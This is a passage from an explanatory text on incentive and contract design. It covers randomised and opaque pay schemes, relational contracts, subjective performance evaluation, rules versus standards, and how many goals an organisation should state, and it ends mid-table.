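In Ederer and colleagues' model, opacity can help even a principal that can measure everything it cares about, because the agent knows something about herself that the principal doesn't.

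The authority now tests both arithmetic and reasoning, and wants every teacher to teach both. Ann finds arithmetic easier to teach and Bea finds reasoning easier. For each of them, the harder subject takes 1.5 times as much effort per point. The authority knows that half its teachers are like Ann and half are like Bea, but can't tell which are which. A teacher minds only the total burden, not how it is split between the subjects, so she has no reason of her own to teach both.

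If the authority could recognise Ann, it would pay her $10 for each point in arithmetic and $15 for each point in reasoning. By the equal compensation principle, she would then be willing to teach both. Since it can't recognise her, it might offer every teacher a choice between two contracts:

- Contract A, meant for Ann, pays $10 a point for arithmetic and $15 for reasoning.
- Contract B, meant for Bea, pays $15 a point for arithmetic and $10 for reasoning.

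But Ann will choose B, because it pays the most for arithmetic, the subject she finds easy, and she will teach nothing else. The authority could add a fixed sum to contract A to persuade her to choose it instead, but that would attract Bea even more strongly, because A pays the most for the subject Bea finds easy.

Changing the amounts doesn't help, as long as each contract makes its intended teacher willing to teach both subjects. Contract A is always worth more to Bea than to Ann, and contract B is always worth more to Ann than to Bea. If each teacher chose the contract meant for her, then:

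A's value to Ann ≥ B's value to Ann > B's value to Bea ≥ A's value to Bea > A's value to Ann

This is impossible, because contract A would have to be worth more to Ann than it is. So when pay rises by a fixed amount per point and teachers know the rates in advance, no menu of contracts can get both teachers to teach both subjects. At best, the authority can get one to teach both while the other specialises.

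Ederer and colleagues propose a coin toss instead. The authority pays β for each point on one test and kβ for each point on the other, and tosses a coin to decide which is which. Teachers know β, k and the odds, but don't learn the result until they have finished teaching. (Here k is the relative weight of the less important test, whereas in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model it is the degree of competition between tasks.) If k is 1, both tests count equally and the toss makes no difference. If k is 0, only one test counts. If k is negative, points on the other test reduce the teacher's pay.

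A teacher who dislikes risk can protect herself by teaching both subjects. Suppose k is 0, the chosen test pays $100 a point, and Ann could raise her class's arithmetic score by 20 points if she put all her energy into arithmetic. For each point she adds in reasoning, she gives up 1.5 points in arithmetic.

| Points added in arithmetic | Points added in reasoning | Pay if arithmetic counts | Pay if reasoning counts | Average pay |
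|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | $2,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 14 | 4 | $1,400 | $400 | $900 |
| 8 | 8 | $800 | $800 | $800 |

If Ann didn't mind risk, she would teach only arithmetic. The more she dislikes risk, the closer she moves to the last row. Bea moves toward it too, from the opposite direction, so the authority doesn't need to know which of them it has hired.

The two tests must also differ enough in importance. If k were 0.8, reasoning would pay only 1.25 times as much as arithmetic even when the coin favoured it, which isn't enough to make up for the extra effort it takes. Ann would teach only arithmetic, however much she disliked risk. In general, if the harder subject takes λ times as much effort as the easier one, k must be below 1/λ. If λ is 1.5, k must be below about 0.67.

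### How much uncertainty is best?

To find the best k, let e be a teacher's effort on the subject she finds easier and h her effort on the harder one. Her cost of effort is ½(e + λh)². When h is the smaller of the two, the authority values her work at (δh + e)/(δ + 1). A larger δ means the authority cares more about the neglected subject. As before, r is how strongly she dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the noise in each test. The correlation between the errors in the two tests is ρ.

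If she teaches both subjects, her total effort, counting each unit of the harder subject λ times, is:

e + λh = β(1 + k) / (1 + λ)

The difference between her efforts on the two subjects is:

e − h = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

The first equation doesn't contain r, so a stronger dislike of risk changes how she divides her effort but not the total. In the second equation, the difference is smaller when she dislikes risk more, the rewards are larger, or k is lower.

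The authority's payoff is the value of her work, minus the cost of her effort, a risk premium for the noise in the tests and another for the coin toss:

payoff = (δh + e)/(δ + 1) − β²(1 + k)²/[2(1 + λ)²] − ½rσ²β²(1 + 2ρk + k²) − (1/2r) ln[(1 + λ)²(1 − k)² / (4(1 − kλ)(λ − k))]

Suppose λ = 1.5, r = 2, δ = 4 and ρ = 0, and β varies with k so that β(1 + k) = 1, which keeps total effort at 0.4. If k is 0, then β is 1 and the difference in effort is ln(1.5)/2, or about 0.20, so the teacher puts 0.28 into her easier subject and 0.08 into the harder one. Her work is worth 0.119 to the authority. Subtracting 0.080 for her effort and 0.010 for the risk of the toss leaves 0.029 if the tests have no noise.

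The table compares this with other values of k and with a contract that has no toss, pays equally for both tests and produces the same total effort:

| Scheme | Effort on easier subject | Effort on harder subject | Value of work | Premium for the toss | Payoff, no noise | Payoff, σ² = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay, no toss | 0.40 | 0 | 0.080 | 0 | 0 | −0.006 |
| Toss, k = 0 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.119 | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.009 |
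| Toss, k = −0.2 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.142 | 0.004 | 0.058 | 0.025 |
| Toss, k = −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.156 | 0.001 | 0.074 | −0.026 |

Without noise, the authority should make the result of the toss matter as much as possible. The premium for the toss falls as k falls, because a teacher who has balanced her effort earns almost the same whichever way the coin lands. As k approaches −1, the payoff approaches 0.08, which is what the authority would get if it knew each teacher's easier subject.

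With a little noise in the test results, k = −0.5 becomes the worst scheme in the table instead of the best. To keep total effort the same, the authority has to raise β from 1 to 2 as k falls from 0 to −0.5, and a larger β magnifies the effect of luck in both tests. A teacher can protect herself against the coin by balancing her effort, but this doesn't protect her against bad luck in the tests, such as half her class having flu. The best degree of uncertainty is therefore intermediate, with k at about −0.2 for this amount of effort.

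Equal pay without a toss is a weak benchmark, though. Ederer and colleagues test whether a toss does better than the best transparent menu. With these numbers, that menu gets one kind of teacher to teach both subjects and the other to specialise, and it is worth about 0.027 without noise and 0.026 with it. All three tosses in the table do better than the menu without noise, but with noise even k = −0.2 falls just short. If the authority also adjusts total effort, the best toss has a k of about −0.3 and is worth about 0.032, roughly a fifth more than the menu. But the authority would get 0.071 if it knew which subject each teacher found easier, so it might gain more by finding that out than by tossing coins.

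### When opacity loses

Ederer and colleagues prove that for any coin toss, some transparent contract brings the same total effort with less risk. So a toss is worthwhile only if it improves the balance of effort enough to outweigh the extra risk, and in several situations it never does. If the authority knows which subject a teacher finds harder, it can pay her more for that subject instead. If a teacher isn't risk-averse enough to teach both subjects, the toss produces no balance at all. And if δ is no larger than λ, the authority's need for balance is too weak to justify the effort of teaching the harder subject.

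A toss also loses if teachers find the two subjects exactly equally hard, because a teacher paid equally for both is then willing to divide her time as the authority asks. Without noise, equal pay is worth 0.125 to the authority in the example. But if the harder subject takes 1 percent more effort and the authority doesn't know which one it is, the best transparent menu is worth about 0.06, while a toss with k = 0 is worth about 0.12. Opacity therefore has the greatest advantage when people have slight preferences that the principal can't see.

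The drop is sudden because, in the model, the two subjects are perfect substitutes for the teacher, so a tiny difference in reward per unit of effort makes her abandon one of them. Real teachers probably like some variety. Ederer and colleagues find that a toss can still do better when the subjects are close but imperfect substitutes, if the authority cares enough about balance.

In their calculations, a toss is also better when errors in the two tests are small or highly correlated. Paying for both tests normally spreads the risk, since good luck on one may offset bad luck on the other. But if the flu lowers both scores equally, spreading pay across them doesn't reduce the risk, so the authority loses little by making one count for more.

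The most important restriction is that pay must rise by a fixed amount for each point after the coin toss. Without that restriction, a transparent contract can always do better than the toss. Suppose a teacher's two scores would earn her either $1,400 or $400, depending on the toss, and she would accept $850 for certain. The authority could promise her $850 for those scores in advance, and set the pay for every other pair of scores in the same way, at the certain amount she would accept. She would have the same incentive to balance her effort, and the authority would save $50 on average for the scores in this example.

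Ederer and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such a contract would be hard to describe and understand. They cite an experiment by Abeler and Jäger in which people facing complicated pay schemes made choices further from the ones that would have earned them the most.

Some non-linear schemes are simple, however. For example, the authority could pay only for the lower of the two scores. In the worked example without noise, both kinds of teacher would then divide their effort equally, and the authority would get the full 0.08 without any toss. The rule would work less well with noisy tests, because luck would partly determine which score was lower. Still, a principal that wants balance should consider measuring and rewarding it before trying secrecy.

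A toss can also be worthwhile even if it brings less total effort. In the worked example with k = 0, teachers under the toss earn an average of 0.5 for each point on either test. A transparent contract that paid 0.5 a point for both tests would raise total effort from 0.4 to 0.5, because teachers would spend all of it on the subject they find easier. But that effort would cost 0.125 and be worth only 0.1 to the authority, so the authority would lose 0.025 even without noise. With the toss, it gains 0.029.

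### Uncertainty that people can't reduce

Firms can also profit from opacity when employees have only one task and nobody is gaming the measure. Haupt and Hitzig (2023), in *Opaque Contracts*, imagine a firm with two equal-sized divisions. Because of taxes and administrative costs, a dollar of bonus costs the firm four times as much in one division as in the other. The firm could announce a separate bonus for each division. Or it could tell everyone, truthfully, that half of employees who meet their target will get a bonus of 0.25 and half will get 2, without mentioning that the amount depends on the employee's division.

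| | Bonus, costly division | Bonus, cheap division | Effort, costly division | Effort, cheap division | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate announcements | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| One vague announcement | 0.25 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

Employees in the costly division work about two-thirds harder after the vague announcement, even though their bonus is smaller, because each thinks she has an even chance of the large one. The firm gains because the prospect of a large bonus motivates everyone, but it pays large bonuses only in the division where they cost less.

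Haupt and Hitzig prove that, for a common type of preferences, the value of this opacity shrinks to zero as employees become more risk-averse. In Ederer and colleagues' model, greater risk aversion makes the coin toss more valuable, as long as risk aversion multiplied by the variance of the noise in the tests (rσ²) stays the same. The results differ because of what people can do about the uncertainty. In the coin-toss model, a teacher can make her pay almost independent of the coin by teaching both subjects, which is what the authority wants. The more she dislikes risk, the more she reduces the coin's effect on her pay, and the less the authority has to pay her for bearing that risk.

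An employee in the firm cannot affect which bonus she gets. If she dislikes risk enough, she works as if she will get the smaller one, so the chance of a larger bonus no longer motivates her. The firm could then tell everyone exactly what they will get, add a tiny amount to it, and get the same effort.

This suggests that a principal considering opacity could ask whether people who are unsure what will count can protect themselves by doing something useful. A student who doesn't know the exam questions can study the whole syllabus, but a driver who doesn't know how an app sets her pay may only be able to guess.

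Haupt and Hitzig also apply their model to ride-hailing, where a platform must decide how to describe pay to drivers who work at busy and quiet times. If busy-time rides simply earn the platform more, it does best to tell each driver what she will be paid, because it especially wants busy-time drivers to make more effort. If the only difference is that paying quiet-time drivers costs the platform more, perhaps because the law makes it pay them while they wait, it does best to give all drivers the same vague description.

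### Randomness in ratings

A school usually can't pay its students, but it can decide what employers learn about them. Xiao (2026), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, works out when a school should make its grades partly random to get students to learn as much as possible. In the model, students know their own ability, choose how much to learn, and earn a wage equal to what employers expect of someone with their grade.

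Even without randomness, hiding some scores can make students work harder. In a simple version of the model, a student of ability 1 learns to level 1 if employers see her exact score, and a student of ability 3 learns to level 3. If the school instead publishes only scores of at least 2, and employers assume that anyone without a score has learned nothing, the weaker student finds it barely worthwhile to reach 2, and the stronger one still goes to 3.

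The school could go further by giving everyone who meets the standard a "pass" and publishing exact scores only for some of them, chosen at random. This helps a weaker student because employers who see only a pass assume she is about as good as the average person with one. Barely passing is therefore worth more, and the school can raise the standard above 2 without making her give up. The school can also publish very high scores more often, so that the strongest students work harder to stand out, but students in the middle learn less.

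Random publication therefore helps only if there are few students in the middle. Xiao proves that it doesn't help with many common distributions of ability, including the bell curve, for which the best scheme sets a minimum standard and reports exact scores above it. If the number of students always rises with ability, a plain pass/fail test is just as good. Every optimal scheme involves chance when the number of students falls as ability rises and, roughly speaking, students of middling ability are scarce compared with both the weak and the strong.

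This kind of randomness works even if students don't dislike risk, since Xiao's students care only about their average wage. They also have only one thing to learn, so the randomness does nothing to spread their effort across subjects. A school worried about students neglecting parts of the syllabus would still need unpredictable questions.

### Fairness, trust and how long secrecy lasts

A fair coin can still lead to unequal pay for equal work. In the worked example with k = 0, two teachers who both put 0.28 into their easier subject and 0.08 into the harder one could earn bonuses of 0.28 and 0.08, depending only on the toss. Under the harsher scheme, with k = −0.5, the bonuses would be closer, at about 0.20 and 0.13, because the scheme leads teachers to balance their effort. But it more than doubles the variation in pay that comes from noise in the tests, so it would seem less fair in a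 year when many children were ill.

The authority could toss one coin for all its teachers instead of one for each. Every teacher would face the same odds as before, and at least the same test would count for everyone. However, all the teachers who are better at arithmetic would win or lose together, so they might complain as a group if the reasoning test were chosen.

How much people object to opacity may depend on what it hides. Teachers in Ederer and colleagues' scheme know both pay formulas and the odds, and can decide whether to take the job on those terms. Employees in Haupt and Hitzig's firm hear a statement that is true of the workforce as a whole but gives each of them a false idea of her own chances. Haupt and Hitzig note that some people might have refused such a contract if they had known what the firm knew. In their ride-hailing example, opacity raises drivers' average welfare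 but can leave some worse off.

Staff may also suspect that the authority has already decided which test will count. In Ederer and colleagues' model, the toss works even if the authority can't commit to fair odds, as long as it has to choose before it sees any scores. If teachers expected arithmetic to count for more, they would teach more of it, and the authority would then save money by paying more for reasoning, which they had taught less. The only stable expectation is that each subject is equally likely to count for more. Real teachers may not reason like this, especially if, as Austin argued, they expect managers to use any available number against them. They would find a public draw easier to believe than a private one.

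A truly random draw can also stay unpredictable indefinitely, because past coin tosses don't help teachers predict the next one. The authority has to keep each result secret only until the teaching is over. It can still publish both averages every year, so teachers get feedback on both subjects even though only one affects their pay.

A fixed but secret formula is much harder to protect. The firm with two divisions gains only while its employees don't realise that the division determines the bonus. Haupt and Hitzig think employees could plausibly miss this, because many other factors could explain the differences in bonuses, such as region or remote work. But employees who compare their bonuses for a few years may well work it out. Exams have a similar weakness, because examiners tend to repeat themselves and students study past papers.

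Organisations that use secret formulas also come under pressure to reveal them. Ederer and colleagues report that many retailers wanted Google to disclose more about how it ranks search results, while Google became more secretive to prevent manipulation. *U.S. News* signalled in 2010 that it would no longer fully disclose how it ranks law schools. Some laws, however, require disclosure. Haupt and Hitzig cite the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to explain the main factors behind what they show people, and American state laws that make employers advertise salary ranges.

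Even if nobody finds out in advance which measure will be used, uncertainty prevents only some kinds of gaming. If a coin toss decides which of two tests will count, teachers have a reason to prepare their classes for both, but not to teach anything that neither test covers. A teacher who is willing to cheat by changing her pupils' answers can also change them on both tests before she knows which one will count.

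## When should judgment replace a written measure?

A head teacher who sits in on lessons can notice things that a test may miss, such as whether a child who got the right answer can explain it. The education authority could let the head decide which teachers have earned a bonus, instead of tying it to test scores. This is *subjective evaluation*, in which reward depends on a person's judgment of the work rather than a formula fixed in advance.

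Many employers rely on judgment even when they have good figures. Investment banks can count a trader's profits every day but still base much of her pay on her managers' opinion of her. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, is famous for paying by the piece. Yet in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on managers' judgment of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Both examples come from *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994), which examines how formulas and judgment work together.

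### A promise that no court will enforce

If the authority has agreed to pay $1,000 for a class average of 70, a teacher whose class reaches 70 can sue for the money. But if it has promised $1,000 for good teaching, it can claim that her teaching wasn't good enough and pay nothing. She will believe the promise only if she thinks the authority would lose something by breaking it. A *relational contract* is an agreement that the parties keep because they value their future dealings.

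In the model that Baker and colleagues propose, an employee whose employer breaks such a promise never trusts another one, though she will still work for a bonus that a court can enforce. The employer therefore keeps its promise if:

(yearly profit with the promise − yearly profit without it) / r ≥ bonus

Here r is the interest rate, and dividing the difference by r gives the present value of receiving it every year from now on. Suppose a teacher who trusts the authority is worth $300 a year to it after her pay, and would be worth $200 a year if it could pay her only by the June test. At 8 percent interest, the extra $100 a year is worth $1,250 today, so the authority won't give it up to save $1,000.

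If the authority improves the June test, it would gain $310 a year with the promise and $240 with the test alone. Trust would then be worth only $70 a year, or $875 in present value, so the teacher should expect the authority to break its promise.

A better test can also strengthen the promise. If the test is so poor that the authority would rather hire nobody than rely on it, a slightly better test makes the relationship more valuable but leaves the authority no better off if it breaks the promise.

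Baker and colleagues' own numerical example shows both effects. In their model, an employee's work moves the formal measure too much on some days and too little on others, and only she knows which days are which. The variance of this effect is the measure's distortion. Solving their equations for an interest rate of 8 percent gives these results, with each bonus as a share of what a success is worth to the employer:

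| Distortion of the formal measure | Bonus for success, as judged by the employer | Bonus for the formal measure | Profit, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal measure | 0.69 | none | 88% |
| 3.17 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 56% |
| 0 (perfect) | 0 | 1 | 100% |

An employer with no formal measure gains by adding a very bad one. But as the measure improves, the employer's promises become less believable, and its profit falls by more than half before it recovers. The measure's distortion has to fall below about 0.06 before the employer does as well as it did with the very bad measure.

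In the model, the employee can always tell when the employer has cheated her. A real teacher may not know whether the head honestly thought her lessons were poor, so she may stop trusting the head's promise even when the head has kept it.

An employer can use a bonus pool, an arrangement that Baldenius and Glover analyse, to reduce its own temptation to underrate staff. The authority commits to paying out, say, $20,000 at each school, and the head decides only how to divide it. The authority then saves nothing by claiming that everyone taught badly, but the head can still give the largest share to her friends.

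Another option is to fix the measure but leave its weight to judgment. The head could look at how each class reached its June average before deciding how much the average should count, and ignore points that came from drilling old papers. Baker and colleagues find that the best contract of this kind usually guarantees part of the payment for the score. The discretionary part is then smaller and less tempting to withhold, but the authority will sometimes pay for points it knows are worthless.

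### Leaving out terms that a court could enforce

A court can enforce the number of hours a teacher works but not how much she cares about her pupils. *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) argues that when a court can't verify some of what one party does, it is often a mistake for the contract to specify everything the court can check. It can be better to leave part of the other party's duties open as well, which the paper calls *strategic ambiguity*, because that party can then respond to what it sees the first party do.

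Sanga (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity: Evidence From Silicon Valley*, illustrates the idea with a small game. A company wants to hire an engineer who will not join a competitor after she leaves. No court will enforce her promise to stay away from competitors, but a court can make the company pay her wage and severance, a payment after she leaves. In each cell, the first number is the engineer's gain and the second is the company's:

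| | Company pays wage and severance | Company pays wage only | Company pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer stays away from competitors | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| Engineer joins a competitor | 4, −2 | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |

If she turns the job down, both get 0. Otherwise she acts first and the company responds, within whatever limits the contract sets.

- If the contract guarantees both wage and severance, she gets 4 by joining a competitor and 3 by staying away. She joins one, and the company loses 2.
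- If it guarantees the wage and rules out severance, she gets 2 by joining a competitor and 1 by staying away. She joins one, and the company loses 1.
- If it guarantees nothing, the company will pay nothing whatever she does, so she turns the job down.
- If it guarantees the wage and leaves severance to the company, the company will pay severance if she stays away (2 is better than 1) and withhold it if she doesn't (−1 is better than −2). She gets 3 by staying away and 2 by joining a competitor, so she stays away, and both of them gain.

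The last contract works only because the company prefers to pay severance to an engineer who kept her word, perhaps because she will keep answering questions about her old projects. If the company would rather keep the money, it needs another reason to pay, such as its reputation with future employees. Sanga shows that in that case, with similar numbers, leaving severance open helps only if the company values next year's profit at between a half and two-thirds of this year's. A less patient company would withhold the severance, while a more patient one would honour the whole bargain without any contract.

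Sanga looked for this pattern in 422 contracts, mostly for executives, from large American technology companies. California doesn't enforce promises not to compete with a former employer, while most other states do if the terms are reasonable. Such a promise appeared in 26 percent of the California contracts and 85 percent of those elsewhere. Among contracts with the promise, 83 percent in California spread severance over at least the period it covered, so the company could stop paying an executive who joined a competitor. Elsewhere 24 percent did, and companies typically paid severance in a lump sum.

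These contracts fit the theory if California courts would refuse to enforce the severance payments too, which Sanga thinks very likely but can't establish for every contract. The public may also lose, because California voids these promises so that people can change jobs freely, and the companies seem to have found a way to discourage that.

### Experiments with unenforceable promises

In *Fairness and Contract Design*, Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2007) let students in Munich choose between a formal incentive and an unenforceable promise. Half the students were employers and half were workers. Each worker chose an effort level from 1 to 10. Her cost rose with effort from 0 to 20 tokens, and each unit of effort was worth 10 tokens to the employer.

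The employer could spend 10 tokens on a system with a one in three chance of catching a worker who did less than the contract required, and could then fine her up to 13. A worker who did too little would therefore lose at most 4.3 tokens on average, which was enough to enforce an effort of 4, since that effort cost her 4 tokens. Alternatively, the employer could promise a bonus for good work and decide afterwards whether to pay it. The students were anonymous and never met the same partner twice, so a selfish employer had no reason to pay the bonus, and workers who expected this had no reason to try.

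Employers offered a bonus in roughly 90 percent of contracts from the sixth round onward. Fehr and colleagues report that workers with a promised bonus usually chose an effort above 5, compared with 2 or 3 under the threat of a fine. Employers earned 27 tokens on average from bonus contracts and lost 9 from contracts with fines. Workers also earned slightly more from bonus contracts, 17.8 tokens instead of 14.4.

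Many employers kept their word, at least in part. They paid no bonus for an effort of 1 or 2 but close to 30 tokens for the highest efforts. But in 21 percent of the cases in which a worker did more than the minimum, the employer paid no bonus.

Paying generously in advance worked much less well. In a separate treatment, employers could choose only between a fine and a fixed wage paid in the hope of hard work. They lost money on average with both, but more with the fixed wage, and by the last three rounds over 80 percent of contracts used fines. A worker who has already been paid will work hard only if she is fair-minded, but even a selfish worker may work hard for a promised bonus, because her employer might be fair-minded enough to pay it.

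Fines did poorly partly because of badly designed contracts. Only 5 of 28 contracts with fines in the main treatment specified an effort level that the fine could enforce. But even the well-designed ones in the other treatment earned employers just 8.6 tokens, about a third of what the bonus earned them. Karakostas, Sonntag and Zizzo (2015) suggest that workers may also have seen the threat of a fine as hostile and responded by shirking. If so, the experiment may exaggerate how much better a promised bonus would do than a formula that pays people for good results.

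Fehr and Schmidt's *Fairness and Incentives in a Multitask Principal-Agent Model* compared piece rates with voluntary bonuses for workers who had two tasks, only one of which a contract could cover. Almost all workers on piece rates ignored the task outside the contract, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Workers who hoped for a bonus put high effort into both tasks, and employers mostly chose to offer the bonus.

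In *Strategic Incomplete Contracts* (2014), Erkal, Wu and Roe tested whether people would leave terms out of a contract even when they could enforce them at no cost. Students acting as buyers and sellers traded a product whose quality ran from 1 to 15, and a quality of 12 created the most value. When a computer could enforce any quality, 81 percent of contracts specified the quality, and the average under those contracts was 11.7.

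In other sessions, the highest quality the computer could enforce was 5. When the same pair had an 80 percent chance of trading again, only 35 percent of contracts used the computer to enforce quality. The rest relied on promises, and average quality was about 7 instead of 5. But 15 percent of sellers delivered the worst possible quality.

When the chance of trading again was only 50 percent, more than half of the contracts specified quality. Leaving quality open brought almost no improvement on average, and over a third of the sellers who were free to choose it delivered the worst quality. So people left terms open mainly when enforcement was crude and they expected to trade again, as relational contract theory predicts.

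Other results fit the theory less well. *Putting relational contract theory to the test* (Erkal, Wu and Roe, 2021) found that people often punished a broken promise in ways that wasted money. *Determinants of Relational Contract Performance* (Wu, 2020) found that whether a pair had cooperated before could matter at least as much as the conditions in the theory. A new head teacher may therefore struggle to make promises that her predecessor made easily, even if she has just as much to lose by breaking them.

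### A trial in Pakistani schools

*Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) compared judgment with test scores as a basis for teachers' raises in 230 schools in Pakistan. Some schools used pupils' test scores. In others, a supervisor, usually the principal or vice principal, rated each teacher's effort to improve learning. The trial's registration, *Subjective versus Objective Performance Pay for Teachers* (2019), specified a scale from 0 to 100 and a short written justification for each rating. In a control group, every teacher received the same raise of about 7 percent.

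Paying teachers based on test scores and paying them based on supervisors' ratings raised test scores by similar amounts. But pupils did worse on other outcomes when pay depended on test scores than when it depended on ratings. Teachers paid based on test scores also taught less well, while those paid based on ratings came to work more often.

In these schools, judgment seems to have brought the benefit of the formula without its side effects. But attendance is easy for a supervisor to see, so some of that improvement may have come from teachers trying to please their supervisor. The supervisors also worked in the same building as the teachers, and an official who visits once a year would have much less information to judge by.

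### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice between precise rules and vague standards. "Do not drive above 50 miles an hour" is a rule, and "do not drive faster than is reasonable" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the choice depends partly on how often a situation comes up. A rule takes more work to write because lawmakers have to settle its content in advance, but people can then apply it easily. A standard is easier to write, but drivers, lawyers and judges have to work out what it means in each case.

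Suppose a rule costs $100,000 to write and $50 to apply, while a standard costs $10,000 to write and $500 to apply. The rule is cheaper overall if there are more than 200 cases. Rules therefore suit speeding, which happens constantly, while standards suit disputes so unusual that nobody could have foreseen them.

Rules are also easier to evade than judgment. From 1696, England taxed houses partly by the number of windows, and some owners bricked up windows to pay less. An inspector told to tax large and comfortable houses could have ignored the missing windows, but he would have had to decide what counted as comfortable, and two inspectors might have disagreed.

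Ederer and colleagues cite David Weisbach's argument that vagueness can reduce the gaming of tax rules. Suppose a company can save $1 million in tax with a scheme that costs $100,000 to set up and has no other purpose. If the scheme satisfies a precise rule, the company gains $900,000. Now suppose the law also forbids arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid tax. If there is a 60 percent chance that a court will reject the scheme, make the company pay the tax and add a penalty of $600,000, the company loses $60,000 on average:

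0.4 × $1,000,000 − 0.6 × $600,000 − $100,000 = −$60,000

Satisfying the wording is no longer enough to keep the company safe. But a company with an honest reason for a similar arrangement may be unsure how the court will decide, and may give up something useful or pay for legal advice it wouldn't need under a rule.

Ederer and colleagues also cite Robert Scott and George Triantis, who argue that vague standards in contracts give parties more reason to honour the spirit of a deal. Courts can provide that incentive only if judges are willing to decide what the spirit was, and they often aren't when the promise is a bonus. Fehr and colleagues describe Scott's study of American lawsuits between 1998 and 2002, in which courts typically refused to enforce a vague promise of a bonus for satisfactory work. An employee with such a promise has to rely on her employer's fairness or concern for its reputation.

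### What judgment costs

In the cases so far, the person judging has mostly been honest and well informed, and the main problem has been the employer's temptation to save money. But managers also have friends and prejudices, and they have to keep working with the people they rate.

Favouritism is hard to prove from ratings alone, since a manager's friends may be better workers. Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul addressed this problem in *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace* (2009) by comparing how managers on a British fruit farm behaved before and after a change in their pay. While managers earned a fixed wage, they helped pickers to whom they had social ties, such as a shared nationality. When the farm began to pay managers according to the pickers' average output, they helped the most able pickers instead, regardless of social ties. Employers can therefore reduce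 favouritism by changing what managers gain from it, although this requires a measure of the managers' own performance.

Managers also tend to rate nearly everyone highly. *The Widget Effect* (2009), by The New Teacher Project, examined teacher ratings in 12 American school districts. In districts that used only "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory", more than 99 percent of teachers received a satisfactory rating. In districts with more rating levels, 94 percent received one of the top two. A principal who gives an honest low rating faces an angry colleague and perhaps a formal appeal, while most of the benefit goes to the school and its pupils. If everyone gets the same rating, a bonus based on it doesn't reward better performance.

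Employers can require managers to spread out their ratings. Johannes Berger, Christine Harbring and Dirk Sliwka tested this in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (2013), a laboratory experiment where supervisors' ratings determined workers' bonuses. Workers produced about 6 to 12 percent more when supervisors had to give different ratings. But the requirement did harm when workers could easily sabotage each other, because a colleague's failure improved a worker's own chances of a good rating.

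People also spend time lobbying whoever judges them. In *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (2023), Alain de Janvry, Guojun He and colleagues ran an experiment with Chinese civil servants who each had two supervisors. Those who knew in advance which supervisor would evaluate them tried to win that one over, while those who didn't know did their jobs better. An organisation can't hide the evaluator's identity in this way if each employee has only one supervisor.

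Discrimination may be the most serious risk of relying on judgment, and the judge may not be aware of it. From the 1970s, many American orchestras held auditions behind a screen. In *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse estimated that the screen raised a woman's chance of getting through certain preliminary rounds by about half, though some of their estimates were imprecise. The orchestras still relied on the judges' ears rather than a count of wrong notes, but they hid information that the judges had no good reason to use. A head teacher observing a lesson can't be screened in this way, because she knows who is teaching.

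Adding a numerical rating doesn't necessarily prevent bias in raises. Emilio Castilla's *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers* (2008) studied a large American company that based raises on performance ratings. Women and members of ethnic minorities received smaller raises than white men with the same rating in the same job and unit, because managers could still decide how large a raise to give for a given rating.

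Organisations have often adopted formal measures to escape these problems, even when they knew the measures were crude. In the nineteenth century, American politicians gave government jobs to their supporters. After a disappointed office-seeker shot President Garfield in 1881, Congress passed the Pendleton Act of 1883, which required competitive examinations for some federal posts. An examination tests only part of what makes a good customs clerk, and candidates can cram for it, but officials could no longer give these posts to relatives or supporters who failed it.

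Measures can also protect the manager from lobbying. Paul Milgrom argued in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (1988) that a firm may gain by limiting its managers' discretion, because employees don't waste time lobbying over decisions that nobody can change. If a school pays teachers by years of service, for example, it can't pay the best ones more, but no teacher has a reason to flatter the head for a raise.

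## How precise should a goal be?

Even a school that pays its teachers by years of service has to tell them what it wants from them. No accepted formula gives the best degree of precision for a goal. The models in earlier sections calculate how strong a reward should be or how much weight to give a score, and nearly all of them take the goal as given. An authority setting a goal has to decide how many aims to state, how exactly to word them and whether to attach numbers, and there is a different kind of evidence on each.

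### How many goals to state

Large companies commonly have 50 to 60 top-level measures, according to research cited in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009). Ethiraj and Levinthal asked whether so many goals cause trouble even when nobody games the measures and all employees want what the organisation wants.

Their simulated organisation has four departments and makes 24 yes-or-no decisions. Each answer adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to every goal, so the goals are roughly unrelated, and the score on a goal is the average of these amounts. In each of 250 periods, a department considers reversing one decision, and does so only if every goal would improve. A teacher who worked like this might consider replacing a worksheet with a group puzzle. Her pupils would reason better, but she would keep the worksheet because the puzzle would make the room noisier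 and the authority has also asked for calm classrooms.

When decisions didn't affect each other, an organisation with one goal improved from 0.50 to about 0.66. With two goals it reached only 0.58, and with eight it stayed where it began. A short calculation reproduces these figures. Any change is as likely to hurt a goal as to help it, so the chance that it helps all G goals is (½)ᴳ. When a change does help, the decision's contribution to each goal rises by a third on average, because that is the average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The final score is therefore:

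½ + ⅓ × (½)ᴳ

The third column of the table uses this formula. The last two columns apply similar reasoning to staff who care about only one goal, and to staff who can add all the goals together and accept any change that raises the total. Every score is an average over all the goals, including any that staff ignore.

| Number of goals | Chance that a change helps all of them | Staff refuse to harm any goal | Staff pursue one goal | Staff weigh all the goals |
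|---|---|---|---|---|
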